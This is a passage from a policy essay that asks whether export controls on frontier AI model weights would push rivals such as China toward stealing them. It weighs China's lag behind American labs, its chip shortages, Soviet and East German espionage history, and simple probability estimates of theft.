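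The longer lead in the table comes from ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, which estimates that China is six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if it could not follow American developers closely. Following includes distillation, reading published research, adopting methods that Americans have already proved, and stealing secrets. The estimate doesn't separate these, so it gives no figure for theft of weights. A control on weights could remove at most part of the roughly seven months that China gains by following.

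If governments and laboratories cut off most of these ways of following, the lead would grow and so would the value of stealing a model. The same would happen if American developers tested new models for longer before release. ChinaTalk argues that such delays would also hold back Chinese developers by leaving them fewer new models to learn from. But a thief inside the laboratory could take the weights before release, and longer delays would make that theft more attractive compared with distillation.

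The ageing of stolen weights protects best against a single theft, because a spy who keeps access to a laboratory can take each new model as it appears. Ageing also gives little protection against a thief with an urgent purpose. Someone who wants to search widely used software for flaws might get most of the benefit in the first few weeks.

An average lag can also hide large differences between abilities. Kimi K3 did far worse than the best closed models in the British and American hacking tests, so stolen Mythos weights would have been much more useful to a hacker than the average suggests. The results for K3, which came out in July, also cast doubt on the suggestion in The American Conservative's *Beijing Wants to Lock Down AI. Washington Should Open It Up* that a Chinese model released in June 2026 may equal Mythos at cybersecurity. But 80,000 Hours expects a Chinese model to match Mythos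 within months, and a control on Mythos's weights will be much less useful once one does.

### What a thief can do with too few chips

According to 80,000 Hours, the United States has roughly 16 times as much AI computing power as China. CSIS says China's shortage is most persistent in running and deploying models, which a thief would need to do to use stolen weights.

The chip shortage means a thief would get less use out of a stolen model before it became outdated. Suppose American developers could finish a large research job in one week by running a model on all their chips. A country with a sixteenth as many chips would need 16 weeks, even if it used all of them. That is more than half of the six and a half months before free models catch up. In practice, those chips would already be in use for the country's own models, so its laboratories would have to give up some of that work to run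 a stolen one. This limit would not apply to a small job that needs only one working copy of the model, which takes about thirty chips.

A shortage of chips also gives a rival a reason to steal weights, because theft gets it a trained model without the chips needed to train one. So chip controls may make stolen weights less useful but more tempting, especially to a laboratory that has good engineers but can't get enough chips for a large training run.

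China may not stay short of AI chips. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, says Chinese factories can almost certainly print millions of high-end dies (the pieces of silicon that do the calculations) in 2026 for Huawei to package into AI chips. A million chips with as much memory as an H200 could hold about 35,000 copies of a 4-terabyte model. At that scale, chip supply would limit only the largest uses. But AEI is arguing for tighter controls on chipmaking machines, so it has a reason to stress the danger. Each die also needs fast memory and careful packaging before it becomes a finished AI chip.

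### What the Soviet Union did when it could not buy

The claim that export controls provoke theft is easiest to test on the Cold War, when Western governments restricted sales of advanced technology to the Soviet bloc and Soviet spies worked hard to get it. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) gives direct evidence that Soviet officials turned to spies when lawful routes failed. It describes a state committee that arranged lawful purchases and scientific agreements. When the committee couldn't get something openly or legally, it asked the intelligence services to get it secretly.

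The Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Soviet Acquisition of Militarily Significant Western Technology* (1985) gives a fuller account. It is unsigned, but the CIA may have had a large part in it. Robert Gates, then the CIA's deputy director for intelligence, sent a copy to an acquaintance with a letter saying that the graphics and style might look familiar.

The paper describes two programmes. In one, the Military Industrial Commission, which coordinated Soviet weapons development, collected designers' requests for particular documents and equipment and reserved about half a billion roubles a year to get them. In the other, the Ministry of Foreign Trade and the intelligence services obtained production equipment in bulk, often through front companies that lied about the final buyer.

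The paper's closest thing to a before-and-after test is the case of Soviet silicon. Before 1980 the Soviet Union lawfully bought hundreds of tons of the pure silicon used to make computer chips. After Western governments restricted sales, it kept getting silicon through illegal diversion. The restriction very probably caused the switch, because the buyer, the material and its purpose stayed the same. But the paper gives no quantities for the years afterwards, so the Soviet Union may have got as much as before, or far less at a higher price. The diversion was also mostly fraud by traders, which is not much like breaking into a laboratory.

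About 76 per cent of the documents and equipment that the Soviets considered most significant were probably classified, under export control or otherwise restricted. This doesn't show that the restrictions caused the theft, because governments restrict the things that matter most to weapons, and spies look for the same things.

The number of requests that Soviet collectors fulfilled each year also rose by about 50 per cent between the late 1970s and the early 1980s, when the United States tightened its export controls after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. This is weak evidence that the controls provoked theft, because the number of requests was growing by about 15 per cent a year anyway, as Soviet weapons programmes expanded. The collectors were also getting more of everything, including unrestricted material. About 90 per cent of the roughly 100,000 documents they acquired each year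 were unclassified.

The Soviet Union would have had strong reasons to collect Western technology even without export controls. According to a 1983 intelligence estimate, released in CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, the Soviets saved a lot of money on military programmes by using Western technology. According to the 1985 paper, documents on the American F-18 fighter's radar saved Soviet designers about five years. No Western government would have sold those documents under any trade policy, so export controls can't be blamed for that theft.

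The Pentagon had its own reasons for publishing the paper. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said that "we are subsidizing the military buildup of the Soviet Union" (Los Angeles Times, 1985). The paper relies heavily on Soviet figures and acknowledges that Soviet managers tended to exaggerate their savings, so it is more reliable on how the Soviets obtained technology than on how much they gained.

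### What East German spying earned

East Germany offers better evidence on whether spying brings economic gains. *Industrial Espionage and Productivity* (Glitz and Meyersson, 2020) uses the archives of East Germany's foreign intelligence service to measure the flow of information from its informants in the West between 1970 and 1989. An earlier draft describes the data as the entire flow. The paper links this information to West German industries and tests whether East Germany caught up faster in the industries on which it received more information.

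They measured catching up by total factor productivity, the amount an industry produces from given quantities of labour and capital. They estimate that without the spying, East Germany's productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 per cent lower by the end of the Cold War. ITIF (2020), a technology policy think tank, reports earlier results from the same project: an overall effect of 10.3 per cent, a gain of 41 per cent in electronics, and a return on the spying of more than 500 times its cost.

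Even with the spying, East Germany remained far behind West Germany. ITIF puts West German productivity at 3.6 times East Germany's. If the published estimate is right, the ratio would have been about 4.2 without espionage.

The main result measures what the spying earned but doesn't explain why East Germany did it. To show that embargoes caused theft, a study would need to compare similar products that became harder to buy at different times, or not at all, and see whether spying increased more for the products whose sales stopped. A return of 500 to 1 suggests that East Germany would have wanted to spy even if it could have bought everything, because it was poor and short of Western currency.

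Two of the findings suggest that China might gain more from stealing weights or research methods than East Germany did. A few high-quality pieces of information produced most of the benefit, and a file of frontier weights is about as valuable as a single piece of information can get. The benefit was also larger in industries where East Germany was closer to the West German level, and China's laboratories are only months behind the frontier.

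According to The Diplomat's *How Does Industrial Espionage Affect Economic Growth?* (2017), the Soviet Union often struggled to use the technology it stole, and copying it often led to technical dead ends. Stolen weights avoid most of this difficulty because a thief can run the model without understanding how its makers built it, though improving on it would be harder.

### Spying and other responses since 2022

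In October 2022 the United States introduced broad controls on sales of AI chips to China. If blocking legal sales provokes theft, spying on chip companies should have increased afterwards, but there is too little public evidence to show whether it did. Linwei Ding, the engineer convicted of stealing Google's chip secrets, started copying files in May 2022, five months before the controls, so they can't have prompted him to start.

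80,000 Hours cites a New York Times report that American officials believe someone was recruited to gather information on Nvidia, and perhaps to push for sales of its best chips to China. If this unproven suspicion is right, part of the aim was to make those sales legal again, which would suggest that China values lawful purchases more than stolen designs. That makes sense for chips, because a country with the designs still has to manufacture them, but it makes less sense for weights.

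The better-documented responses to the chip controls are smuggling, foreign subsidiaries and renting chips abroad, which resemble the Soviet silicon trade more than hacking. Chinese companies can also often use American models lawfully. The Atlantic Council's *Country-based AI controls are failing. The spyware industry demonstrates why* cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. All three parent companies are on a Pentagon list of firms with likely ties to China's military, but export law doesn't stop their subsidiaries from buying these services. OpenAI later suspended users linked to Alibaba over suspected distillation.

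When a government bans the export of weights, a company has less reason to steal them if it can buy the service through a subsidiary, distil the model, use a free one or improve its own. According to the American Conservative article, export restrictions would mainly send foreign customers to competitors, who would then become more self-sufficient. That would hurt American companies, but it wouldn't involve stealing weights.

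RAND's *Buying Time Against AI Proliferation* (2026) formally models how users choose between channels that society can monitor and channels that it can't, based on their relative costs. In the model, raising the cost of a monitored channel may reduce the uncontrolled spread of AI, increase it, or have no effect. On this view, a government should worry most about driving users to stolen weights when it restricts a service that developers can monitor while the weights remain easy to steal. The June letters restricted such a service. An export control on the weight file alone would leave the service open, so it would push fewer customers towards theft.

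### Whether theft is a good substitute for buying

Supporters of controls can accept that some rivals will switch to theft and still think the controls worthwhile, because theft is slower and less reliable than buying. According to the 1985 paper, the Soviets fully or partly met only about a third of their requests each year. The paper takes this as a strong sign that Western security, counterintelligence and export controls had some effect, but it doesn't show how much of that effect came from export controls.

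Slow theft is much less likely to succeed when the secret loses its value quickly. Suppose a spy service has a one-in-three chance each year of stealing any particular item, roughly the Soviet rate. If the item stays valuable for five years, the service has an 87 per cent chance of getting it in time. If the item is a model that stays ahead for six and a half months, the chance is only about 20 per cent. A modern hacking group may be much faster than the Soviet services were, but it would still face a deadline that the people stealing radar designs didn't have.

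Governments can also disrupt theft in ways they can't disrupt a lawful sale. In 1983, twenty-five countries expelled 141 Soviet officials, many of whom held posts connected with the foreign trade ministry. A spy service needs time to replace the people it loses. Hackers lose less when they are discovered, because they can work from home, but the victim can close the hole they used and check for the same hole elsewhere.

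The argument from cost is weaker. Theft may cost more than a lawful deal, but a determined state will compare it with the cost of training its own model, which can be hundreds of millions of dollars. If an attempt costs $10 million and has a one-in-five chance of success, the state should expect to spend about $50 million for each model it steals, still much less than training would cost. A control makes theft a poor bargain only if it comes with security that makes attempts fail much more often.

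Displacement would also have to be large to cancel the benefit of a control, unless theft was already likely. In the earlier formula, a control that fully closes the lawful route leaves the rival better off only if the chance of theft rises above

T + L(1 − T).

If the chance of a lawful transfer (L) is 30 per cent and the chance of theft (T) is 20 per cent, T would have to more than double, to 44 per cent, to cancel the benefit of controls. When T is already 80 per cent, as in the earlier example, a rise to 86 per cent is enough. Even that small rise isn't certain, because a major intelligence service that already wants the weights badly may have little extra effort to add.

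The benefit also depends on L, the chance that a rival would get the weights lawfully without controls. If L is 5 per cent and T, the chance of theft, is 50 per cent, a rise in T of 2.5 percentage points would cancel the benefit. But a rival that had almost no chance of getting the weights lawfully loses almost nothing when a government blocks lawful access, so it has little new reason to steal them.
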